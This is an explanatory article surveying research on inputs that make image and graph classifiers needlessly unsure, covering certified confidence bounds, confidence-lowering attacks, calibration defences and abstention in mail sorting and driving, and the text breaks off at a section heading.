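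The differences between the six networks at smaller radii are more informative. At 0.15, DNN-1 and DNN-2 did worst, and they also had the lowest test accuracies, at 97.75% and 97.95%. Yet the researchers recommend DNN-2 for safety-critical uses because of its robustness score, which averaged 32 over 100 pictures, compared with 54 to 84 for the other five. Lower scores are better, and they appear to be estimates of Q for the lead between labels. DNN-2 therefore appeared the most resistant to a change of label, even though it was among the worst at maintaining high confidence. An engineer who chose a network by its robustness score alone could end up with more abstentions.

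The experiments show that uncertainty examples exist near some pictures, but not how common such examples are, because the researchers report no rate over a test set. They judged for themselves that people would still see the original digit or object in the altered pictures, and didn't ask any participants to label them. They also tested ImageNet classifiers, but only for robustness, and for one picture they allowed changes only within a 50-by-50-pixel square.

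### Thin regions that can still be close by

Xu, Ruan and Huang describe the areas where all decision boundaries meet as very sparse, but don't measure their size or shape. Simple geometry helps explain why uncertain regions can be both rare and easy to reach.

Suppose a straight path runs from a picture where the score for "3" is 10 higher than the score for "8" to one where it is 10 lower. If the other labels are negligible, the margin is below 10 percentage points only while the two scores differ by less than about 0.2. If the difference changes steadily, that is 2% of the path. The uncertain region around a boundary between two labels is therefore like a thin sheet.

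A near tie among ten labels is much rarer because nine leads have to be small at once. If each were small in 2% of pictures, independently of the others, all nine would be small in about one picture in 2 quadrillion. Real scores aren't independent, but the calculation shows how quickly the share shrinks as more labels have to tie.

Two-dimensional drawings of this region can also be misleading, because they can show the boundaries between three labels meeting at a single point. An image of a digit has 784 pixels that can vary, and a tie among ten labels imposes only nine conditions. If the scores vary independently enough for such a tie to exist, the tied images normally form a surface with 775 dimensions. An image may therefore be close to some part of this surface even though hardly any random image would land on it.

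Small changes to many pixels can reach such a surface because their effects add up. Suppose the lead of "3" over "8" is 10, and changing any pixel by a full unit shifts that lead by 0.13. Changing one pixel by 0.1 then shifts the lead by only 0.013. If all 784 pixels change by 0.1, each in the direction that reduces the lead, the total shift is 784 × 0.1 × 0.13, or about 10.2, which is enough to eliminate the lead. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out and the lead typically shifts by only about 0.4. A directed search can therefore find uncertainty examples that a million random variants miss.

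### A guaranteed minimum confidence

A guarantee needs a limit on the network's behaviour that holds for every picture in the ball, including untested ones. One way to get this limit is to change the classifier so that its confidence can't fall abruptly. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) do this in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, running the network on each copy and averaging the probabilities.

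The average changes slowly because the noisy copies of two similar pictures largely overlap. In the worst case, the network gives the label a probability of 100% on one side of a flat boundary and 0% on the other, and the change moves the picture directly toward the bad side. Even then, the average confidence in the label after a change of L₂ size R is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

Here p is the average confidence before the change, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

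Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and, in their main tests, a σ of 0.25. Suppose the average confidence over those copies is 90%. To allow for sampling error, with a 0.1% risk of being wrong, their method reduces this to 89.4%. The formula then gives these minimum values:

| Size of the change (L₂) | Guaranteed average confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
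| 0.31 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 23% |

If a system abstains below 50%, no change of size 0.31 or less can make it abstain on this picture. This guarantee against needless abstention covers only small changes. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, it covers changing every pixel by only about 0.011, or 3 of the 255 brightness steps. DeepQuant's search with a limit of 0.1 could change every pixel by 25 steps.

The basic formula uses only the average confidence, so it can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the network gives every noisy copy a confidence of exactly 55%. The same average could come from a mixture of 100% and 0%, so the formula guarantees a confidence above 50% only up to a distance of about 0.03. Kumar and colleagues derive a second bound that uses the whole distribution of confidences. In this example, with 100,000 copies, it extends the distance to about 0.29, within which the label is stable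 even though the confidence is low.

They also apply their method to the margin, which is closer to the definition of an uncertainty example. If the average margin over the noisy copies is 85 percentage points, even the basic bound guarantees that it stays above 10 points for changes up to about 0.32. Within that distance, the smoothed classifier has no uncertainty examples by the 10-point rule, and no adversarial examples either if people still see the original label.

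A guarantee for the label alone is much weaker. Ordinary randomised smoothing counts the predicted label for each noisy copy as one vote, whether the network's confidence is 51% or 99%. The label can therefore be safe from small changes to the input even if the network has low confidence in it for every copy. Kumar and colleagues found many ImageNet pictures with a large guaranteed radius for the label but low confidence.

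The guarantee for confidence applies only to the average over noisy copies of a picture, so the original network might still be unsure about a picture in the same ball. Noise can also lower the average confidence on an easy picture before anyone attacks it, and 100,000 runs per picture is a lot of computation for a sorting machine. The researchers also point out that the bound doesn't show that the confidence was accurate in the first place.

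*Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes a test of this method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The guaranteed minimum was lower on average for pictures altered by an attack that lowered confidence than for the original pictures. The difference was not large given the very wide error bounds, so the test is weak evidence either way.

### Limits on calibration, and estimates that resemble proofs

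Limits on the confidence for each picture can also be used to limit a classifier's calibration error over a whole set of pictures. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) start with predictions whose labels can't change within a given radius of the input and whose confidence must stay in a known range. They then ask how badly calibrated the classifier could become if an attacker altered every picture.

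The worst case can be computed exactly for the Brier score, which here is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. A correct prediction scores worst when its confidence is at the bottom of its allowed range, and a wrong prediction scores worst at the top. If the confidence of a correct prediction must stay between 60% and 95%, the prediction can contribute at most (1 − 0.60)², or 0.16. When the network correctly labels a picture that people find easy, the worst case is therefore as much underconfidence as the limits allow.

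The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues use a numerical search to choose the bins and confidences that make the error as large as possible. On CIFAR-10, the worst error they found for models conventionally trained against attacks was 10.9% at an L₂ radius of 0.05 and 56.4% at a radius of 1. Further training against attacks on calibration reduced the error at radius 1 to 47.1%. Like DeepQuant's search, this one may miss a worse case, so they call the result approximate, unlike their limit on the Brier score.

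In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both the noisy copies and the special training. They measure how steeply confidence changes at the original picture, multiply this by the radius, and use the result in a limit on calibration error. The calculation is quick and works with any ordinary network, but confidence can change much more steeply elsewhere in the ball.

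This is a particular problem when the network starts out very confident, because softmax is nearly flat there. Suppose a network with two labels is 99.9% confident and the lead between its scores falls by 50 per unit of distance. The slope of its confidence at the picture is about 0.05, so the estimated drop over a distance of 0.1 is half a percentage point. The lead actually falls from 6.9 to 1.9, which reduces confidence to 87%, a drop about 26 times as large as the estimate.

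Fillioux and colleagues tested their limits on 11 sets of medical images with random noise and four kinds of attack, using a radius of 0.1. When the test images resembled those used to calculate the limits, the limits held in 90% to 99% of confidence bins. On three sets where the images differed, the limits held in as few as 23% of bins for one network, ResNet-18. The method may be useful as a rough warning, but the limits fail too often to support a safety guarantee.

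The software that calculates a limit can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier programs for certifying labels could approve unsafe outputs in ways an attacker could exploit. One cause was power iteration, which estimates how much a layer of the network can stretch a change in its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a limit that is too low, much like a Q from an incomplete search. They wrote a replacement and proved that the code itself meets its specification.

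### Proofs that allow low confidence

Other researchers prove properties of the original network for all possible inputs, not just those near one picture. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) check whether every input with a confidence above κ has the same label as all its close neighbours. Their program works with two copies of the network, one for each input in a pair, and looks for a pair that breaks this rule. If it proves that no such pair exists, the guarantee also covers untested inputs.

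The program can't handle the softmax curve exactly, so it approximates the curve with 35 straight segments and adds an allowance for the error. The allowance is about 1 percentage point for two labels, but it grows with the number of labels. The paper's formula gives 51 points for ten labels, so a useful proof for a digit classifier would need a better approximation.

The tests used networks of up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data, such as credit applications. For the credit network, the program found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70% and proved that the rule holds above 75%. But the rule still allows uncertainty examples. An input with 80% confidence and a neighbour with 51% satisfy it as long as their labels match.

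A newer program, TwoSafe, handles much larger networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks with up to 500 units in a layer and 561 inputs. TwoSafe represents many inputs at once as a geometric shape and calculates a shape that must contain all the resulting outputs. It also tracks the difference between two neighbouring inputs as they pass through the network.

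These shapes are usually a little too large. In a small example from the paper, the true output ranges from 0 to 2, but the ordinary version of the calculation gives a range from 0 to 3. This kind of error is safe because it can't make the program approve a network that breaks the rule, though it can prevent the program from proving something true. An incomplete search, by contrast, can miss a violation of the rule.

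The TwoSafe paper also introduces a weaker rule, under which two neighbouring inputs need the same label only if the network is confident about both. The paper argues that this rule makes sense when a person checks the low-confidence cases. But the network would pass even if an attacker could push its confidence below the threshold on every easy input, and a person would then have to check them all.

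A guarantee can also hold only because no valid input meets its condition. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest confidence threshold above which a network keeps its label under small changes to the input. When larger changes were allowed on a dataset about incomes, the search returned thresholds that no valid input could reach.

To exclude uncertainty examples, a rule would have to set a minimum for the network's confidence on the neighbour as well. For example, if the network is more than 90% confident in a label for one input, the rule might require it to be more than 60% confident in the same label for every close neighbour. The second number has to be lower than the first. If both were 90%, no ordinary network that recognises both 3s and 8s could satisfy the rule for all inputs. The network would have to stay more than 90% confident in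 the label 3 through a series of small steps from a clear 3 to a clear 8, but the two labels must tie somewhere on the way.

Even the workable version would start from inputs on which the network is already confident. It would protect an easy 3 from a small change that makes the network unsure, but it would not help with the 3 on the envelope, because the network's confidence is already only 39% on the unchanged image.

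## Attacks that lower confidence, and defences against them

An attacker can make a mail-sorting machine send more letters to human clerks by lowering its confidence on digits it reads correctly. The machine's accuracy stays the same, so an operator who checks only for misread addresses would not notice the attack.

### Attacking confidence without changing the label

In 2021 Galil and El-Yaniv published an attack of this kind called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). If the network's top label is right, ACE moves the picture towards the decision boundary, which lowers confidence. If the label is wrong, ACE moves the picture away from the boundary, which raises confidence. If the label changes, ACE halves the change to the picture and tries again, up to 15 times. Only the attack on correctly labelled pictures can produce uncertainty examples, but the two together undermine the confidence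 ranking that an abstaining system relies on.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the strongest attack on EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 77.67%. According to the introduction, about 20% of the most confident answers were wrong, but according to a caption, almost all of the most confident 20% were wrong. The tables support the caption. Averaged over every level of coverage, selective risk rose from 0.069 to 0.553. If the classifier had been more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, the average would have been 0.223 × (1 + ln(1/0.223)), or about 0.558, so the attack came close to the worst possible order. A system that answered only the fifth of inputs it was most confident about would have been wrong nearly every time and withheld nearly every right answer.

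This attack could change each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. With a limit of 0.0005, the average risk still rose to 0.292. A change that small is about an eighth of a step, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would normally erase it. An attacker would have to alter the values just before they reach the network.

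Those figures are for an attacker who knows the network's internals. Galil and El-Yaniv also tried the attack without that knowledge, calculating the changes on ten other networks and using only the target's labels. With changes limited to 0.05, EfficientNet's average risk rose to 0.301. In both cases the attacker has to know which of the network's answers are right, or have another model that can guess well. An attacker who only wants more abstentions doesn't need this information and could lower the confidence of every answer.

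Lowering confidence takes a smaller change than flipping the label because the picture doesn't have to reach the decision boundary. Suppose a network with two labels gives "3" a score 4 points above "8", for a confidence of 98%. To flip the label, an attacker has to remove the whole lead. Getting the confidence below a threshold of 80% requires removing only 2.6 points, or about 65% of the lead, and getting it below 95% requires removing about 26%. Producing an exact tie takes almost as large a change as flipping the label.

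ACE also has an easier goal than flipping a label, which either succeeds or fails. ACE does some damage as soon as it makes the network less confident in one right answer than in one wrong answer.

More elaborate confidence scores gave limited protection. With a limit of 0.0005, the average risk rose to 0.269 for a single ResNet-50 but only to 0.134 for an ensemble of ten. With a limit of 0.005, the risks were 0.555 and 0.511, so the ensemble had lost most of its advantage. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a design that uses a separate output to learn when to abstain. On CIFAR-10, attacking that output directly raised one version's error rate on the pictures it answered from 0.67% to 7.72%. Attacking the ordinary softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%, even though the system didn't use that confidence to decide when to abstain.

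### Underconfidence attacks

In their 2023 paper, Ledda and colleagues distinguish two attacks by the harm they do. Lowering a model's uncertainty threatens a system's integrity, because the system then relies on answers it should have treated as uncertain. Raising uncertainty threatens its availability, meaning its ability to work when needed. Their example is a medical system that gives a doctor extra work by reporting needless uncertainty about a tumour. They define both attacks but implement only the one that lowers uncertainty, which they compare to ordinary adversarial attacks.

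They also point out that an uncertainty estimate has no true value to check it against, so they call uncertainty estimates wrong if high values no longer go together with mistakes. Inputs that people classify easily offer a more direct check, because if a network is unsure about a digit that everybody reads at a glance, its uncertainty is too high.

*Calibration Attacks* implements the underconfidence attack. Its program minimises the margin between the top label and its closest rival without changing the top label. It stops when the margin falls below 1 percentage point or it runs out of attempts. One version uses the network's gradients. The other changes the input, checks the network's output probabilities, and keeps the changes that shrink the margin.

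The second version gave these results on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (a set of object photographs) and German traffic signs. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet.

| Pictures and network | Accuracy | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 43 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 93.5% | 88.2% | 40.4% | 62 |
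| Caltech-101, ResNet | 96.6% | 93.6% | 60.5% | 260 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 96.1% | 82.5% | 53.6% | 274 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 103 |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 88 |

With averages this low, a system that abstains below 80% confidence must abstain often. If the average is 46.5%, it can answer at most 58% of the pictures, because 0.58 × 0.80 is about 0.465. It must abstain on the other 42% or more. The network is wrong on only 12% of the pictures, so the system withholds right answers on at least 30%. The true share is probably higher, since this calculation assumes zero confidence on every picture where the system abstains.

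The withheld pictures are uncertainty examples if people still find them easy and the margin is below γ. The attack on CIFAR-100 was already highly effective when it could change each colour value by up to 0.05, or about 13 steps. A change that small rarely stops people from recognising a picture.

Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 pictures on which ResNet was about 90% confident, the program needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by 10 points and 36.5 to raise it by about as much. Softmax partly explains the difference. With two labels, going from 90% to 80% reduces the gap between their scores by 0.8, but going from 90% to 99% increases it by 2.4. From 80%, raising confidence by 10 points takes 1.5 times as large a change in the gap as lowering it by 10, and it also took 1.5 times as many queries on average (9.8 against 6.5). For ViT,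 however, raising confidence from 90% took 44 times as many queries as lowering it, which softmax can't explain.

Underconfidence attacks can be hard to detect, depending on the pictures. The researchers tested three standard detectors of adversarial examples and scored each by the probability that it rated an attacked picture as more suspicious than an unaltered one. On CIFAR-100, one detector scored 1.00 against the usual version of the query-based attack but 0.71 against the underconfidence version. On traffic signs, all three detectors scored between 0.89 and 0.95 against gradient-based underconfidence attacks.

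Attacks designed for one network partly carried over to others. ResNet's average confidence fell from 92% to 78% on pictures altered to confuse ViT with the query-based version of the attack, and to 73% with the gradient version. The researchers also averaged the two networks' outputs. The gradient version lowered this pair's average confidence from 92% to 64%, but the pair's calibration error was still only 0.048. Accuracy can't differ from average confidence by more than the calibration error, so the pair's accuracy must have fallen to 69% or less. The attack had evidently changed many of the pair's labels too, which would make it much easier for an operator to notice.

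### Pulling every label towards the same probability

An attack that minimises the margin can succeed completely and still leave the top label with a confidence of almost 50%, if the rest goes to a single other label. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Trap* that the worst case for a network with C labels is a confidence of 1/C, when all the labels are equally probable. They also found that reducing the margin can easily change the label, which ends the attack, because it lowers the top label's confidence while raising the second label's.

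One attack targets graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their connections, such as citations between scientific papers. It adds or removes connections to one item to minimize the KL divergence of the network's output from the uniform distribution. For C classes, this divergence equals log C minus the entropy. If a change flips the predicted label, the attack switches to a second objective to restore the original label. It also keeps several partly changed graphs in case the most promising one fails.

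In a test on 100 items, this attack succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 36 points. A simpler attack based on the margin succeeded on 76 items and lowered confidence by 29 points. Changing connections at random lowered it by 24 points, so about two thirds of the first attack's effect didn't depend on choosing which connections to change. People can't classify an item in a large graph at a glance, so we learn more from these results about how to attack confidence than about uncertainty examples.

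Dang and colleagues also prove that an ideal underconfidence attack would leave a calibration error equal to accuracy minus 1/C, where C is the number of labels. This formula implies that accurate networks with many labels are the most vulnerable. In their experiments, however, the calibration error after the full attack reached 0.162 on PubMed, a graph of medical papers with three labels, but at most 0.027 on a graph of arXiv papers with 40. The theorem assumes that the attacker can make all the labels equally probable, but the attacker in the experiments could change only a few connections. The formula therefore gives the greatest possible damage and is a poor guide to which networks are easiest to attack.

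For images, Ledda and colleagues used a similar objective in their 2024 paper, which they revised in 2025. They minimise the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the network's output:

−(1/C) Σ log pₖ

This is the divergence D from Xu, Ruan and Huang's search plus a constant, log C. The attack therefore has the same goal as DeepQuant's gradient-free search but uses gradients. It also misses two-way ties, as that search does. Since the objective doesn't require the label to stay the same, some of the pictures may be low-confidence errors.

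### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues run this attack and its opposite on each picture and measure the entropy that each one reaches. They call the range between the two results the uncertainty span:

span = H(f(x + δ↑)) − H(f(x + δ↓))

Here δ↑ is the change that raises uncertainty and δ↓ is the change that lowers it. For example, if an attacker can move a picture's entropy between 0.2 and 1.1, the span is 0.9. A small span means neither attack has much effect. Both attacks are searches that may miss the most effective change, so the true span may be larger than the measured one.

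The researchers measured the spans of 23 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to adversarial examples. All 23 had gone through adversarial training, in which the training program repeatedly alters pictures slightly to fool the network and trains it to give the original label anyway. They used 8,000 pictures from each dataset and allowed changes of up to 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

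| | Networks | Smallest mean span | Largest mean span | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.335 | 0.920 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1.348 | 2.272 | 6.91 |

The CIFAR-10 figures leave out one network with a span of 0.149. Its design can hide useful gradients from an attack, so Ledda and colleagues mark the result as unreliable. The ImageNet spans are larger mainly because the maximum entropy is higher with a thousand labels. As a share of maximum entropy, the spans are similar, at 15% to 40% for CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% for ImageNet.

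A small span isn't always a good sign. A network that gave all ten labels a probability of 10% for every picture would have a span of zero and be useless. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable span has a milder version of this problem. It is right on 86% of unaltered pictures, but its average confidence is about 39 percentage points lower than its accuracy, so an attacker can't make it much less sure.

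The ranking also can't show that adversarial training reduces the span, because it includes no conventionally trained networks. Galil and El-Yaniv did compare the two kinds of training for ACE, using an ordinary EfficientNet and a version trained partly on adversarial examples. They concluded that the training gave no significant protection, though their figures show some against the smallest changes. With a limit of 0.0005, the average risk rose to 0.145, compared with 0.292 for the ordinary version. With a limit of 0.005, it reached 0.570, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 0.553. They suggest that training on smaller changes might help more.

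### How adversarial training lowers confidence

Ledda and colleagues also offer a theory of why adversarially trained networks are underconfident. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the true probability of A for a certain picture is z. Ordinary training gives the best average result when the network's probability for A, written α, equals z. In adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is right by an amount β, so the average loss becomes

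−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

To find the best α, they set the derivative to zero:

z/(α − β) = (1 − z)/(1 − α − β)

Multiplying out and solving for α gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

The network should therefore report a probability closer to one half than the true one. With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, it should report 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.77. An attack can then lower this by another 0.2, to 0.57. The label is still right, but the system would abstain with a threshold of 80%, and it would do so even without an attack. The effect grows with β:

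| β | Confidence on the unaltered picture | Confidence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.10 | 86% | 76% |
| 0.20 | 77% | 57% |

On a very easy picture, z is close to 1 and α is close to 1 − β. With β = 0.2, confidence therefore cannot exceed 80%, even on the clearest picture.

Lower confidence doesn't in itself protect the network from an underconfidence attack. With the same β of 0.2, an attack would reduce a network's confidence from 77% to 57%, or from 95% to 75%. The lower starting point does limit the loss in the 5% of cases where B is the right label, because the attack can reduce the probability of B from 0.23 to 0.03 rather than from 0.05 to 0. Protection against underconfidence has to come from a smaller β. Adversarial training should reduce β, because a network that keeps its label under attack also stays away from the boundary, where entropy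 is highest. But β is an input to the formula, so the formula can't be used to calculate how much the training reduces it.

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only two labels and assumes that training reaches a theoretical equilibrium. It also assumes unlimited data and treats β as the same at every confidence level. This last assumption matters for easy pictures, because if an attack instead shifted the network's scores by a fixed amount, the network could compensate by widening the gap between them. Training would then push confidence towards 100% for a picture whose label is certain.

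The measurements do support the general prediction. On unaltered pictures, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 7 of the 8 ImageNet networks were underconfident. Nine of the CIFAR-10 networks were still underconfident after an attack that tried to make them overconfident. (The paper's formula for signed calibration error subtracts in the wrong order, but its text and its calibration curves agree that these networks were underconfident.)

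A system that abstains when a network's confidence is below 80% can withhold many right answers even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 network with the best record against label-changing attacks is right on 93% of unaltered pictures, but its average confidence is only about 66%. Confidence can't be below 10% with ten labels, so at least about a fifth of the pictures must be below 80%. Since the network mislabels only 7%, the system would withhold right answers on at least 13% of unaltered pictures, many of which people would probably find easy.

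The theory is less successful at predicting which networks are the most underconfident. A larger β should increase both the underconfidence and the span, at least for moderate attacks on easy pictures. But among the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with reliable results, those with larger spans tended to be less underconfident. The five with the smallest spans were underconfident by 27 to 39 points, and the five with the largest spans by 9 to 15. The networks differ in design, extra training data and training method, and these differences may affect confidence more than β does.

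### Recalibration before and after an attack

Adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident in general. Temperature scaling can restore their confidence on unaltered pictures, but it also magnifies the effect of an attack. In the two-label example, a temperature of 0.41 raises the network's confidence from 77% back to 95% on the unaltered picture, but only from 57% to 66% on the attacked one. The attack then lowers confidence by 29 points instead of 20. A system that abstains below 80% confidence would now answer the unaltered picture but still abstain on the attacked one. This is an improvement if attacks are rare, though scaling restores only the confidence that adversarial training took away.

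*Calibration Attacks* compares several defences against a stronger attack, which lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, much like ACE. These are the calibration errors for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
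| Training on calibration attacks | 84% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling didn't help because engineers choose the temperature on ordinary pictures, where the network's confidence was roughly right. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by 9 points. Training on calibration attacks, one of the defences the researchers proposed, protected the network less than standard adversarial training but also lowered accuracy less.

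The existing method AAA and the researchers' other proposal, compression scaling, both adjust the network's outputs after training. Compression scaling moves low confidences into a narrow range near the top. It does well on the measure in the table because the network is usually right and an attack does most of its damage by lowering confidence.

A system with a good calibration error can still abstain on the wrong pictures. Compression scaling seems to leave the order of the confidences unchanged, so if the attack has left a wrong answer with higher confidence than a right one, it still has higher confidence after scaling. As with temperature scaling, an operator could get much the same result by lowering the threshold, which would also let more wrong answers through.

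Dang and colleagues found that, for graph networks, methods designed for graphs often withstood attacks better. One of them, DCGC, adjusts the weights of a graph's connections. On Cora, a graph of computer science papers, its calibration error was 0.028 under both the simple attack and the full one, while the error with temperature scaling rose from 0.048 under the simple attack to 0.089 under the full one. DCGC wasn't better everywhere. On PubMed, its error under the full attack was 0.065, less than half that of temperature scaling, but it had started almost that high.

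### Abstaining as a defence

Many defences against adversarial examples make the classifier abstain on suspicious inputs. This prevents mistakes, but an attacker who wants the classifier to abstain can make it do so by triggering the defence.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that such a defence involves a trade-off. They define two error rates for a classifier with two labels and fixed decision boundaries. The ordinary error rate is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. The adversarial error rate is the share of altered inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining. If the classifier abstains on a larger region of inputs, the ordinary error rate rises and the adversarial error rate falls. A classifier that always abstains has an ordinary error rate of 100% and an adversarial error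 rate of zero.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions. Abstaining counts as a failure on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. If it counted as a full error on both, a larger region could only make both rates worse. The theorem is still useful for design. For inputs described by a single number, Al Makdah and colleagues show that the best region is one where widening any edge slightly gives the same reduction in adversarial errors for each extra ordinary error.

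The usual measure of robustness counts every abstention on an altered input as a success, which can hide a serious weakness. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of CCAT, an earlier defence that trains a network to have low confidence on altered pictures. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejects only 1.82% of unaltered test pictures, and it does well by the usual measure with changes of up to 0.4. Yet for 99.30% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps, can make it abstain, even though people can read the altered digit just as easily.

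Chen and colleagues propose a penalty for abstaining that falls as the change to the input gets larger. One version is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where r is the size of the change, ε is the largest change considered and t controls how fast the penalty falls. With ε = 0.4 and t = 1, the penalty for abstaining is 0.95 after a change of 0.02 but only 0.25 after a change of 0.3. The penalty for a wrong label is always 1. This suits uncertainty examples well, because people are more likely to find a picture easy to classify if it has changed only a little. Size is an imperfect substitute for asking them, though, because closing the two gaps in a 3 changes only a small part of the picture but turns it into an 8.

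They also prove that a classifier can benefit from abstaining even if abstaining on small changes counts as an error. Take a classifier with two labels and make it abstain on every input within 0.1 of its decision boundary. Suppose that it must answer correctly after changes of up to 0.1 but may abstain after larger ones, up to 0.4. It can then fail on a correctly labelled picture in only two ways:

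- A change of up to 0.1 takes the picture into the region where the classifier abstains. The picture must then have been within 0.2 of the boundary.
- A change of up to 0.4 takes it through that region and out on the other side, where it gets the wrong label. The picture must then have been within 0.3 of the boundary.

Without the option to abstain, the classifier would fail on every picture within 0.4 of the boundary. Abstaining reduces that distance to 0.3. The benefit disappears if the classifier has to answer correctly after changes of up to 0.3, because these could move any picture within 0.4 of the boundary into the region where the classifier abstains. If it has to answer after every change of up to 0.4, abstaining increases the distance within which it fails. The classifier always abstains on an easy picture that already lies within 0.1 of the boundary, as the 3 on the envelope might.

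Chen and colleagues based a training method on this analysis. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the combined loss from wrong labels and abstentions by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks not used in training.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a newer defence, in which a second network, the verifier, checks the classifier's label. Both networks receive the same picture, and the system abstains if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. The researchers set a separate threshold for each label so that the system rejects about 5% of unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10 it rejected 5.6%. The classifier mislabelled about 7%, so in principle it could have mislabelled every rejected picture. But the verifier's accuracy was only 86%, compared with 93% for the classifier, so the system probably also rejected some correctly labelled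 pictures.

The verifier stopped fewer than half of the successful label-changing attacks in 11 of 12 tests against attackers who knew how it worked. On CIFAR-10, 57% of attacks got past it under the same per-pixel limit as in training, and 96% did under a limit on straight-line distance.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test attacks that aim to make the system abstain. These should be easier than getting a wrong label accepted, because an attacker only has to lower the verifier's confidence in a right label to block it, rather than fool both networks. If the system also has a threshold on the classifier's confidence, the attacker can target whichever network's confidence is easier to lower.

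## What happens in deployed systems when the classifier is unsure

The harm from a needless abstention depends mostly on the fallback. When a mail-sorting machine abstains on a digit it had classified correctly, a clerk loses a few seconds. If a car's classifier does the same at 45 miles an hour, somebody may have to take over at once.

### The handover argument

Xu, Ruan and Huang call uncertainty examples a safety risk mainly because of shared driving, where a network makes most of the decisions and a person takes over when necessary. A driver would expect trouble in thick fog, but may stop concentrating in a scene they find easy because they assume the car can handle it too. If the network has no clear label for something in that scene, the car hands control back to a person who isn't watching the road.

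The opposing view is that abstaining is the safe way to fail, because it gives a person or another machine a chance to find the right answer, while a confident error leads directly to a wrong action. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said autonomous vehicles generally stop and request remote help when they are unsure.

Cases where stopping would have been better are easy to find. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* describes the recall of 3,791 driverless taxis because a software problem could let them drive onto flooded roads. One empty car had driven into floodwater. It should have stopped and requested help, whatever its software's confidence was.

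Both views can be right because they assume different fallbacks. Xu, Ruan and Huang are considering a distracted driver who has only seconds to react. The opposing view works best for a car that can stop somewhere safe and wait for a competent person to answer.

### When abstaining is worth the cost

Chow's rule, which gave the thresholds for misrouted letters earlier, tells a system to abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. In symbols, this is (1 − p)E > F, where p is the probability that the network is right, E the cost of an error and F the cost of the fallback. The rule assumes that the clerk always reads the digit correctly and in time. If the fallback fails with probability h, and its failures are as costly as the network's own errors, the system should abstain only when

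(1 − p)E > F + hE, or p < 1 − h − F/E.

Suppose an error does 1,000 units of harm and using the fallback does 10. If the fallback always works, the system should act on its own answer only when that answer has at least a 99% chance of being right. This threshold falls to 94% if the fallback fails 5% of the time. If the fallback is a driver who fails to respond properly to 30% of sudden handovers, the threshold falls to 69%, so a car with an 80% chance of being right should act on its own answer. A better design would slow the car down first, which doesn't require the driver to do anything.

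An uncertainty example is the worst case for this kind of handover. The network may report 39% confidence in its top label when that label has a 99% chance of being right. Acting on the label would go wrong 1% of the time, compared with 30% for handing over to the distracted driver. The same underconfidence does very little harm when the handover is to a clerk who has plenty of time to read the digit.

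### When many inputs need help at once

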